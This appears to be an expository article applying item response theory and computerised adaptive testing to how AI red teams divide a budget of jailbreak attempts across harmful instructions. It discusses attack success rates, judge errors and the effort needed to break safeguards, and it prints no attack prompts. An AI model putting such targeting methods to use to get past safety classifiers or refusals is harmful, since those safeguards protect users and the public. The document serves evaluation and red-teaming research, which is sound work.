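# Allocating jailbreak attempts by estimated difficulty: what computerised adaptive testing offers red-teaming budgets

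## Adaptive exams and red-teaming budgets: the two practices compared

In computerised adaptive testing, a computer chooses each exam question based on the person's earlier answers. People who do well get harder questions and people who struggle get easier ones, and both usually finish sooner than they would on an exam where everyone answers every question. In AI red-teaming, people deliberately attack an AI system to find where its safeguards fail before malicious users do. A red team also has to decide what to try next, and each attempt uses part of its budget. This similarity makes it tempting to borrow methods from adaptive testing, the older practice.

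### Jailbreak attempts and what they cost

Jailbreaks target language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers safeguard these models by training them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and often by adding separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". The word can mean a single success or a technique that works on many different requests, which specialists call a universal jailbreak.

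A smaller unit is more useful for budgeting. An *instruction* is one harmful request from a fixed test set, which the model should refuse. An *attempt* is one try at getting the model to comply with one instruction, and it either succeeds or fails. The *target model* is the model under attack. The *attack method* is the person or program that produces the attempts, and when dividing up a budget it can be treated as a process that succeeds with some probability.

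Developers run their own red teams and hire others. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks in house and gave four private red-teaming firms access to the model and its safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic takes reports from outside researchers through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. Governments also run red teams. The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before a jailbreak succeeds, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature carried by The Star. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT at the time.

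Running those thousands of prompts takes computing time. OpenAI puts one measured portion of its automated red-teaming at 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the models that generated the attacks. Red-teaming also takes a lot of expert time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took experts minutes on one and several hours on the other, roughly 40 times as much effort. Effort also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his red team's work at the institute, Xander Davies gives about five hours for one area of harm and about ten minutes for others. These are times for finding a universal jailbreak, so they don't show how much effort each attempt on a single instruction takes, but they do suggest that it would be a mistake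 to assume all harmful requests are equally hard to get a model to answer.

Spending continues after a jailbreak first works. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost is the price per attempt multiplied by the number of candidate jailbreaks and the number of attempts on each, and proving that a jailbreak works reliably costs far more than seeing it work once.

When a model is well defended, most of the red-teaming budget is spent on prompts that it refuses. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes tests in which Scale AI used 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation on 44% of them. The two best closed models each did so on under 1%, so at least 1,831 prompts produced no violation on each.

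### What an attack success rate counts

The *judge* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or, often, another language model. The decision can be difficult because a response can sound compliant but contain nothing useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifier-based safeguards, human red-teamers worked on eight harmful queries and a language model graded the responses against a rubric. A response counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. A different threshold can change the result for the same responses, which is one reason Oathout and colleagues advise red teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts.

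Most jailbreak studies report an *attack success rate*, which depends on the test set, the attack method, the target model and the judge. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas researchers compute the share of *goals* met, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal is one instruction, so a goal met only on the fiftieth attempt can count as a full success.

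So the number of attempts matters enormously. Suppose that one attempt on an instruction succeeds with probability $p$, which is that instruction's *success rate*, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one attack method reached an attack success rate of 0.89 and another reached 0.31. The first method had 392 responses per instruction to pick from and the second had only one, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

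The natural remedy is to state the *budget*. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model, since every attack from outside the model has to make them and anyone can count them. It gives each instruction at most $B$ calls and stops at the first success. The attack success rate at budget $B$ is the share of instructions on which the attack succeeds within $B$ calls. Computation on the attacker's own side is counted separately. On one target model, one attack method led another by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at a hundred. OpenAI similarly reports its own tests by budget, but from the defender's side. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$.

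Even with a fixed budget, an average can hide how success rates vary across instructions, and allocation is interesting only because they vary. Suppose that in one test set of ten instructions, attempts always succeed on two and never on the other eight, while in another set of ten, each attempt has a 20% chance of success on every instruction. Both sets have an expected attack success rate of 20% with one attempt per instruction, but with ten attempts the first stays at 20% and the second rises to 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real models. Across most of the settings that control a model's randomness, the average one-attempt success rate stayed around 0.2, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because the success rates for more instructions had moved from practically zero to slightly above it.

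The judge adds errors of its own. If $\alpha$ is the true rate of success in single attempts, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models, both with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If it recognises 90% of the successes on one model and wrongly passes 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 0.60. If the corresponding figures on the other are 76% and 16%, it is 0.46. Two equally safe models would seem to differ by 14 percentage points. Repetition makes false alarms worse. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, independently each time, then an instruction that can never succeed still has a 64% chance of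 at least one recorded "success" in 50 attempts.

### How an adaptive exam saves questions

Adaptive exams have existed since the 1970s. Today they include the GMAT for business school admission, the US licensing exam for nurses, the US military's aptitude battery and, more recently, the SAT for college admission.

An adaptive exam saves time by leaving out questions whose answers are predictable. An examinee who has just solved two quadratic equations will almost certainly get 7 + 5 right, so asking it takes time and reveals almost nothing. A question far too hard for the examinee is wasted for the same reason. A fixed exam has to serve weak and strong examinees alike, so everyone gets many questions that are much too easy or much too hard for them.

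An adaptive exam starts from a pool of questions, called *items*, with known properties. The first item is usually of middling difficulty because there is no information yet about the person's *ability*, the hidden trait that the exam measures. After each answer, the computer revises its estimate of that ability and picks the unused item that should improve the estimate most. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the exam reaches its maximum length. Two people may see almost entirely different items, but their scores can still be compared because a statistical model places people and items on one scale. An adaptive exam can typically be half as long as a fixed one and at least as precise.

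### Matching the exam to the red team

Researchers have already applied adaptive testing to AI safety, at least for ranking models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) treated language models as examinees on six safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for safe behaviour. Each request was an item, and a safe response was a pass. Their adaptive procedure ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks did (a rank correlation above 0.90) with at least 80% fewer responses, wherever that level of agreement was attainable. The largest saving was 99.9%, with a handful of requests replacing 5,694.

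For a red team with a limited number of attempts, the correspondence would run as follows.

| Adaptive exam | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Examinee | Target model |
| Question (item) | Instruction |
| Wrong answer | Successful attempt |
| Marking key | Judge |
| Exam length | Attempt budget |

The attack method is missing from the left-hand column because an exam puts its question directly to the candidate. A red team uses an attack method to put each instruction to the target model, and a better method makes every instruction more likely to succeed. The success rate therefore depends on the attack method, the target model and the judge as well as the instruction.

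In the third row of the table, "difficult" has opposite meanings in the two columns, because a wrong answer by the examinee is a success for the red team. Spagliardi and colleagues call an item difficult when even fairly safe models tend to respond to it unsafely, which makes it an easy instruction for an attacker. A request that every model readily refuses is an easy item, but an attacker would find it very hard to get a model to comply.

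Two separate terms prevent the confusion. *Item difficulty* takes the model's side: it is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing the item. *Attack difficulty* takes the attacker's side, and is the logarithm of the odds that an attempt fails:

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

An instruction has an attack difficulty of 0 if half of all attempts on it succeed, 2.2 if one in ten succeeds, 4.6 if one in a hundred does, and −2.2 if nine in ten do. For a given target model, instructions with high item difficulty tend to have low attack difficulty. A red team estimates attack difficulty when it divides up its attempts.

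### Where the match is loose

Before an exam begins, the exam board tries out its items on a large sample, sometimes as many as 1,000 people, and estimates the items' properties from the answers. This step is called *calibration*. Spagliardi and colleagues did the equivalent with the recorded responses of other language models. A red team that tries a new attack method on a new target model often has no such records, so it has to estimate attack difficulty from a few trials of its own. These trials use some of the budget that the estimates are supposed to save.

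Exams also normally include each question only once, since a person who has seen a question remembers it. A language model usually responds with some randomness, and in a fresh conversation it has no memory of the last attempt, so the same instruction may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. The red team must therefore also decide whether to retry a failed instruction, and how many times.

An exam is meant to measure. Some red-teaming is too, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that much of it serves as an "existence proof": the team wants examples of bad behaviour and need not estimate how often it occurs. The two aims can favour different instructions. An instruction on which jailbreak attempts almost always succeed adds little to a measurement of the target model, but a failure on it takes the fewest attempts to find.

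Suppose a red team has 100 instructions and 2,000 attempts. *Even allocation* gives every instruction the same number of attempts in rotation, here up to twenty. Suppose the first attempt succeeds on 60 instructions and all twenty fail on each of the other 40. If the team stops working on an instruction once an attempt succeeds, it will have used 60 + 800 = 860 attempts and have 1,140 left. It could keep rotating through the remaining 40 instructions, or it could estimate which ones it is most likely to succeed on and concentrate on those, as an adaptive exam concentrates on the questions that suit the candidate. Can estimates from so few trials direct the remaining attempts better than rotation does?

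## How item response theory defines difficulty and discrimination

Adaptive exams use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to place test-takers and items on a common scale. Each model gives the probability that a test-taker passes an item, based on the test-taker's ability and a few numbers that describe the item.

The two-parameter logistic model is the usual starting point:

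$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of passing, $\theta$ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, which is a positive number. The expression $\exp(x)$ means $e^x$, where $e$ is about 2.718.

Ability and difficulty affect $P$ only through the gap between them, and the discrimination $a$ sets how strongly $P$ responds to that gap. When $\theta=b$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half, whatever the value of $a$. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.73 chance of passing if $a=1$ and 0.88 if $a=2$. For a test-taker one unit below, the chances are 0.27 and 0.12. The difference between the two test-takers' chances is therefore 46 percentage points when $a=1$ and 76 when $a=2$.

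On a safety benchmark, where a safe response is a pass, an attempt succeeds when the target model fails the item, so the instruction's success rate is $p=1-P$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a(\theta-b).$$

The left-hand side is the attack difficulty. It equals the discrimination multiplied by the gap between the target model's ability and the instruction's item difficulty $b$, so raising $b$ lowers it.

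### Lord, Birnbaum and Rasch

The theory goes back to the American psychometrician Frederic Lord, whose doctoral thesis appeared as a monograph in 1952. As Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, Lord noted that the same person scores lower on a hard test and higher on an easy one, even though their ability stays the same. Adaptive exams depend on this distinction between scores and ability.

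Early versions used the cumulative normal curve. The statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic curve in technical reports of 1957 and 1958. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, notes that the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere if the logistic exponent includes a factor of 1.7. Many textbooks keep that factor, so a discrimination of 1 in their tables is 1.7 in the formula above. Some recent papers on AI evaluation, including Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the exponent as $a\theta-b$, so their $b$ has to be divided by $a$ to give a position on the ability scale.

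In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model, in which every item has the same discrimination, usually set to 1. With that value, a test-taker one unit abler than another has $e$ times the odds of passing any given item. The estimate of ability depends only on how many items a test-taker passed, not on which ones. When discriminations differ, a pass on a more discriminating item should count for more, and Birnbaum shows that the right weight is the item's discrimination, $a$.

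Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether to allow unequal discriminations. Rasch's followers treat equal discrimination as a requirement of measurement and discard items that don't fit, while others let $a$ vary because it varies in real tests. Birnbaum had evidence for the second view from 3,805 people who took five language tests. The correlation between passing an item and scoring well on the whole test varied from item to item at least five times as much as sampling error could explain. Large adaptive exams use both approaches. The US nursing exam uses Rasch's model, and the US military's aptitude battery, the ASVAB, uses a three-parameter model.

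For a red team, the dispute determines whether a ranking of instructions can carry over from one target model to another. Suppose instruction A has $a=2$ and $b=0$, and instruction B has $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$. On a target model with ability −1, attempts succeed 88% of the time with A and 56% with B. On a safer model with ability 2, they succeed 2% of the time with A and 22% with B. The ranking reverses, which cannot happen under Rasch's model.

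### How much a single response reveals

Let $u$ be 1 if the test-taker passes and 0 if not. The logarithm of the probability of that response is $u\ln P+(1-u)\ln(1-P)$. Its slope with respect to ability shows which way, and how strongly, the response should move the ability estimate. Since $P$ itself changes with ability at the rate $aP(1-P)$, the slope works out as

$$a(u-P).$$

Apart from the factor $a$, this is the observed result minus the predicted one, as Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on applying test theory to AI. An expected response hardly moves the estimate. At the true ability the slope averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

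$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P).$$

Item information, $a^2P(1-P)$, peaks at $a^2/4$ when $P=0.5$. It falls to $0.09a^2$ when $P$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and to about $0.01a^2$ when $P$ is 0.99. For the same $a$, an instruction that the target model refuses 99 times in 100 therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information per response as one that it refuses half the time.

Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With $a=1$, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 responses to items with $P=0.5$, 45 to items with $P=0.9$, or about 400 to items with $P=0.99$. This does not apply to a red team that only wants an example of a failure.

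Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the peak, but it also makes the peak narrower. When the test-taker's ability is two units from the item's difficulty, an item with $a=2$ yields 0.07 units of information, less than the 0.10 from an item with $a=1$. A highly discriminating item is therefore a poor choice when the test-taker's ability is not yet even roughly known.

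### Guesses and slips

In the two-parameter model, a weak enough test-taker has practically no chance of passing. That is wrong for multiple-choice questions, where anyone can guess. The three-parameter model adds a lower limit $c$:

$$P=c+(1-c)F,$$

where $F$ is the two-parameter probability from before. Birnbaum motivates it with a simple story: the test-taker knows the answer with probability $F$, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability $c$. With four options $c$ should be about 0.25, though the fitted value often comes out lower. At $\theta=b$ the chance of passing is now $(1+c)/2$, or 0.625 in this case, so $b$ no longer marks an even chance.

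Guessing also makes a pass weaker evidence of ability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proves that a lower limit of $c$ multiplies an item's information by $1-c/P$, where $P$ is the probability of passing. The paper studies job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant, and $c$ is the chance of passing by handing in the assistant's work unchanged. When a candidate's ability equals the item's difficulty, $c=0.25$ leaves 60% of the information and $c=0.5$ leaves a third.

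On a safety benchmark, $c$ would be the chance that even a thoroughly compliant language model gives a response that counts as safe. It could be well above zero for an instruction that needs expertise, because the model may try to help but produce nothing useful.

A four-parameter model adds an upper limit $d$, so that $P=c+(d-c)F$. The gap $1-d$ is the slip rate, the chance that even the most able test-taker fails. People slip when they are inattentive, and a very safe language model might slip because its responses vary randomly. A judge's false alarms have the same effect on the recorded results.

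Slips matter more than guesses to a red team facing a well-defended target model. If $d=0.98$, the recorded success rate can't fall below 2% and the attack difficulty can't rise above 3.9, however safe the model is. When $c=0$, slips multiply the information by $1-(1-d)/(1-P)$, by the same algebra that Peh and colleagues use for guessing. If the target model would pass an instruction 99% of the time without slips, a slip rate of 2% reduces the instruction's already small information to a third.

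### Calibration, step by step

Calibration estimates $a$ and $b$ for every item from a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. An entry $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if test-taker $i$ passed item $j$, 0 if they failed it, and blank if they never saw it. Given the test-taker's ability, the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The maximum likelihood estimates are the item parameters that make the observed table most probable.

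The abilities are unknown too, however. Estimating them all alongside the items adds another unknown with every new test-taker. On a test of fixed length, Truong and Koyejo explain, the item estimates then never settle on the true values, however many people take part. *Marginal maximum likelihood* avoids the problem by assuming that abilities follow a distribution $\varphi(\theta)$, usually the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averaging over it:

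$$L=\prod_i\int\Big[\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{Y_{ij}}\,(1-P_j(\theta))^{1-Y_{ij}}\Big]\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Software usually maximises this by alternating between two steps. Starting from provisional item parameters, it first calculates how probable each ability on a grid is for each test-taker, given that test-taker's row of the table. It then adjusts the item parameters to fit those probabilities. Under Rasch's model, this means moving each item's difficulty until the expected number of passes equals the observed number in its column. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

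Fixing the mean and standard deviation also settles an ambiguity, because no probability would change if every ability and difficulty rose by 3, or if all of them doubled while every discrimination halved. The zero point is therefore a convention, and an ability of 0 means average among the test-takers in the calibration. The same instruction would have a lower $b$ if it were calibrated on a sample of safer language models.

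An instruction that every language model in the sample refuses causes a different problem, because its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Analysts handle this with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values that they set before seeing the data. Common choices listed by Truong and Koyejo are a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 for difficulty, and a skewed distribution with most values between about 0.4 and 2.7 for discrimination. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the difficulty estimated for such an instruction then depends mostly on the prior.

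Exam developers calibrate questions on large numbers of people. One of Lord's early computer runs used 3,000 examinees and 90 items. In 1983 the US military calibrated questions for the adaptive version of its aptitude battery on more than 138,000 people. NCSBN, the organisation that runs the nursing exam, collects calibration data during the exam itself, and says each candidate answers at least 15 unscored "tryout" items.

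AI benchmarks, by contrast, have many items and few test-takers. Truong and Koyejo use one collection of 217,268 questions answered by 172 language models, and drop any question with fewer than 30 test-takers. Under Rasch's model, one response carries as much information about difficulty as about ability, typically around 0.2. Even if all the abilities were known exactly, 30 responses would leave a standard error of about 0.4 on an item's difficulty, compared with 0.07 from 1,000 responses. An error of 0.4 is enough to shift the predicted chance of a correct answer from 50% to 40% or 60%.

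### One trait, independent responses, stable items

Item response theory rests on assumptions that Hambleton and Jones call strong. One is that the items measure a single trait, so that the more able of two test-takers has the better chance of success on every item. This is a demanding condition for a safety benchmark. If one language model is better at refusing weapons instructions and another is better at refusing hacking instructions, the order of the models reverses between the two areas, and no single ability score can describe both. Differences in difficulty between areas of harm are not a problem if the order stays the same, because $b$ can account for them.

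The responses must also be independent given ability, meaning that for a test-taker of known ability, passing item 1 must not change the chance of passing item 2. Several questions about one text break this rule, so exam boards often treat them as a single item. A harmful-request test set with ten rewordings of one instruction has the same problem. If the target model always treats all ten alike, they provide only as much information as one response, and a standard error calculated from ten is too small by a factor of about three. An attack method that learns from its failures also breaks the rule, because its later results depend on earlier ones.

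Item parameters must also remain stable between calibration and use. Gorham (2005), in *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years*, reports that the nursing exam still used some difficulty estimates made ten years before, and that nobody had yet checked the live data for drift. Relying on old estimates may be tolerable for nursing candidates, but a red team can hardly do so, because its item parameters describe an instruction combined with an attack method and a judge, and changing the method or the judge can shift them.

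Jo and Wilson object more broadly that test theory treats mistakes as random noise, while the errors of AI systems shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Because a benchmark usually has one wording per question, the effect of that wording can't be separated from the question's difficulty without assuming that such effects cancel out on average over all natural wordings. This is a serious concern for jailbreak attempts, because much of what an attack method does is change how a request reaches the target model.

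### Why one target model is not enough

A red team often has a single target model and many attempts. Suppose that, over a very long run, the target model refuses 90% of the attempts on some instruction. The attack difficulty is then 2.2, and

$$a(\theta-b)=2.2.$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. The discrimination could be 1, with the target model 2.2 units above the instruction's difficulty. It could equally be 2 with a gap of 1.1, or 0.5 with a gap of 4.4. More attempts make the estimate of 2.2 more precise, but they can't separate the three unknowns.

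Adding instructions doesn't help, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns. The two-parameter model can fit any set of success rates from a single target model perfectly, except rates of exactly 0 or 1, if $\theta=0$ and $a=1$ throughout and each $b$ is minus the attack difficulty. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the two-parameter model is right. Birnbaum made the corresponding point about a single item taken by many people. Any rising curve will fit that item, because the choice of curve only defines the ability scale, and the theory can be proved false only when there is a second item.

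The undetermined numbers matter when the target model changes. On a second model that is one unit less safe, attempts will succeed 15% of the time if the instruction's discrimination is 0.5, 23% if it is 1, and 45% if it is 2. On the first model, the success rate was 10% in all three cases.

To estimate discrimination, the team needs test-takers of different abilities. With two target models, it can set the ability of the less safe one to 0 and the safer one to 1, and each instruction's discrimination is then the difference between its two attack difficulties. Estimating the parameters this way uses all the data, so the team needs a third target model to test whether the two-parameter formula holds.

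Rasch's model partly solves this problem by setting every discrimination to 1. Differences in attack difficulty between instructions are then the differences in item difficulty with the sign reversed, and they should be the same on every target model. Only the overall level of attack difficulty still depends on the target model's ability. But Rasch's model assumes that discriminations are equal, and attempts on one target model can't test that assumption.

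Repeated attempts on one target model give a success rate for each instruction, provided that something varies between attempts. Language models set to minimum randomness often give the same response to the same prompt every time, in which case exact repeats add no information. Success rates are enough for dividing the remaining attempts if the target model, attack method and judge stay the same, because the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $p$, whatever combination of ability, difficulty and discrimination produced it. The team needs item parameters only when it wants to use evidence from other models or apply its own evidence to them.

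## How an adaptive test chooses the next item

An adaptive test treats the item difficulties and discriminations from calibration as exact, so the test-taker's ability is the only unknown. To estimate it, the test repeatedly selects an item, records the response, updates the ability estimate and checks whether to stop.

### One pass through the loop

The ability estimate usually starts at 0, the average in the calibration sample. The standard selection rule, *maximum information*, picks the unused item with the largest Fisher information, $I_j=a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$, at the current estimate $\hat\theta$.

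Suppose the pool holds three items.

| Item | Discrimination $a$ | Difficulty $b$ | Information at −0.52 | Information at 0 | Information at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

When the ability estimate is 0, the algorithm chooses B. B gives four times as much information as A because its discrimination is twice as high. C discriminates as sharply as B, but a test-taker of ability 0 would pass it only 5% of the time, so the response is too predictable to reveal much.

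Now suppose the test-taker passes B. The likelihood of that response keeps rising with ability, so the maximum likelihood estimate is plus infinity. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate until the test-taker has at least one pass and one failure. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, explains that exams often use a Bayesian estimate early on, then switch to maximum likelihood at the end because the Bayesian estimate leans towards the average.

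A Bayesian estimate combines the responses with a prior, usually the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *maximum a posteriori* estimate is the most probable ability given both, and with this prior it satisfies

$$\hat\theta=\sum_j a_j\bigl(u_j-P_j(\hat\theta)\bigr),$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. After a pass on B, the solution is 0.52. The *posterior mean* averages over all possible abilities, weighting each by its probability, and comes to 0.61. A failure would have given −0.52 or −0.61.

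The next item therefore depends on the response to B. C gives more information than A after a pass, but far less after a failure. If the test-taker passes B and then fails C, the maximum a posteriori estimate falls only from 0.52 to 0.41, because a failure was likely. A pass on C would have raised it to 1.32.

The last step is to check whether to stop. Many exams use a fixed length, which gives everyone the same workload, while others stop at a target standard error. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11, because $1/0.3^2=11.1$. That takes 12 items like B or 45 like A, if their difficulties match the test-taker's ability. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items.

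The share of items passed is useless as a score, because the algorithm tries to select items that the test-taker has about an even chance of passing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to a commercial AI agent, warns that the pass rate on the selected questions need not match the rate on the whole benchmark. To estimate the whole-benchmark rate, the software has to use the final ability estimate to calculate the probability of passing each item, including those it did not ask. If a red team chose instructions this way, its raw attack success rate would drift towards 50% wherever the test set had enough suitable instructions, and a safe target model could look much like an unsafe one.

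### Choosing while the estimate is still poor

Maximum information relies on the estimate being roughly right, and after two or three responses it may be far off. One remedy averages an item's information over all the abilities that are still plausible:

$$\int I_j(\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{responses})\,d\theta.$$

This is *posterior-weighted information*. Before the first response, the posterior $p$ is the prior, and the averages are 0.61 for B, 0.31 for C and 0.21 for A. B is still the best choice, but C now ranks above A because C would be very informative if the test-taker's ability were near 1.5, whereas A would be at most mildly informative at any ability.

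*Global information* addresses a related weakness. Fisher information measures how well an item separates abilities that lie very close together, but early in a test the algorithm may need to tell 0 from 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different the response probabilities are at two abilities, however far apart they lie:

$$K_j(\theta)=P_j(\hat\theta)\ln\frac{P_j(\hat\theta)}{P_j(\theta)}+\bigl(1-P_j(\hat\theta)\bigr)\ln\frac{1-P_j(\hat\theta)}{1-P_j(\theta)}.$$

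With $\hat\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, this gives 0.43 for B, 0.17 for C and 0.12 for A. The algorithm adds up the divergences over a window around the estimate. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the window extends $3/\sqrt t$ on each side after $t$ responses, which is 3 after the first response and 0.5 after the thirty-sixth.

Both rules optimise only the next item. A third approach, *a-stratification*, saves the most discriminating items for later, when the algorithm can match their difficulty to the test-taker's ability. Suppose the pool has items with $a=1$ and $a=2$ at every difficulty, and the test has one early place and one late place to fill. An item with $a=2$ gives about 0.61 units of information on average at the start and nearly 1.0 once ability is well known. For $a=1$ the figures are 0.21 and 0.25. Using the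 less discriminating item first gives about 1.2 units in total, compared with 0.9 for the other order.

The gains from these refinements seem modest. Han cites simulations in which averaging the information improved on the standard rule for test-takers of extreme ability. Zhuang and colleagues also review selection rules that machine-learning systems learn from large response records, and note that these have not yet replaced the statistical rules in practice.

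### Content, exposure and cost

The most informative items may all come from one topic. To balance topics, some exams compare each topic's share of the items so far with its target share, and take the next item from the topic furthest below its target. If a safety test has targets of 40% hacking, 30% weapons and 30% fraud, and its first ten instructions are five on hacking, four on weapons and one on fraud, the eleventh would be on fraud. The algorithm would then pick the most informative fraud instruction, even if a hacking instruction would be more informative. This makes the score somewhat less precise, but without it a high score might reflect good refusals in only one area of harm.

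Maximum information also uses a few highly discriminating items over and over. According to Han, operational exams rarely use the rule in its pure form because candidates can pass popular questions on to one another and much of an expensive pool goes to waste. The simplest form of *exposure control* picks at random among the five or ten most informative items. Antal, Erős and Imre (2010), in *Computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 100 tests from a pool of 171 items. Choosing among the top ten made item use only slightly more even, lowering the standard deviation of the items' usage counts from 17.7 to 14.8. The *Sympson-Hetter method* limits how often each item is used by giving a selected item only some of the time. If the algorithm would select an item in half of all tests and the limit is 20%, it uses the item 40% of the times it is selected and otherwise moves on to another item.

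Zhuang and colleagues recommend exposure control for AI benchmarks too, because a model's training data may include the questions. Exposure control would also make sense for a red team that returns to the same developer, since the developer may train the next model on the instructions that exposed failures.

Items also differ in cost. Developers charge for model use by the token, a word fragment, and a long reasoning problem can use many times as many tokens as a short factual question. Cost-aware selection divides each item's information by its expected cost. If A uses 100 tokens and B uses 1,000, A gives less information per response but more per token. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would then take 45 items like A (4,500 tokens) or 12 items like B (12,000 tokens). A red team could use the same ratio whenever attempts on some instructions cost more than on others, for example because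 an expert has to judge the responses.

### Tests that decide only pass or fail

A licensing exam may only need to decide whether the candidate is above the pass mark, not produce a precise score. A *classification test* saves items by stopping as soon as it can make that decision with enough confidence. It often uses the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

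The examiner first chooses one ability just below the pass mark and one just above it. After each response, the software divides the probability of that response at the higher ability by its probability at the lower one, and adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to a running total. With a 5% limit on both wrong passes and wrong fails, the test stops with a pass when the total reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ and with a fail when it reaches −2.94.

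Suppose the pass mark is 0, the two abilities are −0.5 and 0.5, and every item is like B. The probability of passing an item is 0.27 at the lower ability and 0.73 at the higher, so each pass adds 1 to the total and each failure subtracts 1. The test ends when the numbers of passes and failures differ by three. A candidate of ability 1 needs about four items on average, and a candidate at the pass mark needs nine. Estimating ability to within a standard error of 0.3 took twelve items.

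A pass/fail test only has to determine which side of the pass mark a candidate is on, so the best items are those that give the most information at the pass mark, whatever the current ability estimate. All candidates can therefore receive the same items in the same order, and only the length of the test has to adapt. Red teams face a similar decision about when to give up on an instruction, except that it depends on a success rate instead of an ability.

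### Savings on capability benchmarks

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used adaptive testing to measure what language models can do. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) combined the two-parameter model, maximum information and maximum a posteriori estimates in a method called Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on the recorded responses of 102 language models, then tested saved copies of six other models from different stages of training. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the method gave more valid and stable results than random selection did with fifty times as many items.

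Their experiments also show how much of the gain comes from adaptive selection. They used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table gives the average error in rank.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by share correct | Random items, scored by ability estimate | Adaptive items, scored by ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
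| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

At every test length, most of the improvement comes from scoring by ability, which needs calibrated items but no adaptive selection. Adaptive selection matters more for stability. With 500 items, it cut the jitter between successive copies of a model by more than half, while ability scoring on random items didn't reduce it at all. Adaptive selection also avoided defective questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU averaged 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random one.

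*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system that draws on a larger record of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS uses the three-parameter model and posterior means, picks each item at random from the five most informative, and stops once it has used at least 30 items and reached a target standard error. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, it needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items to reach a standard error of 0.1. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

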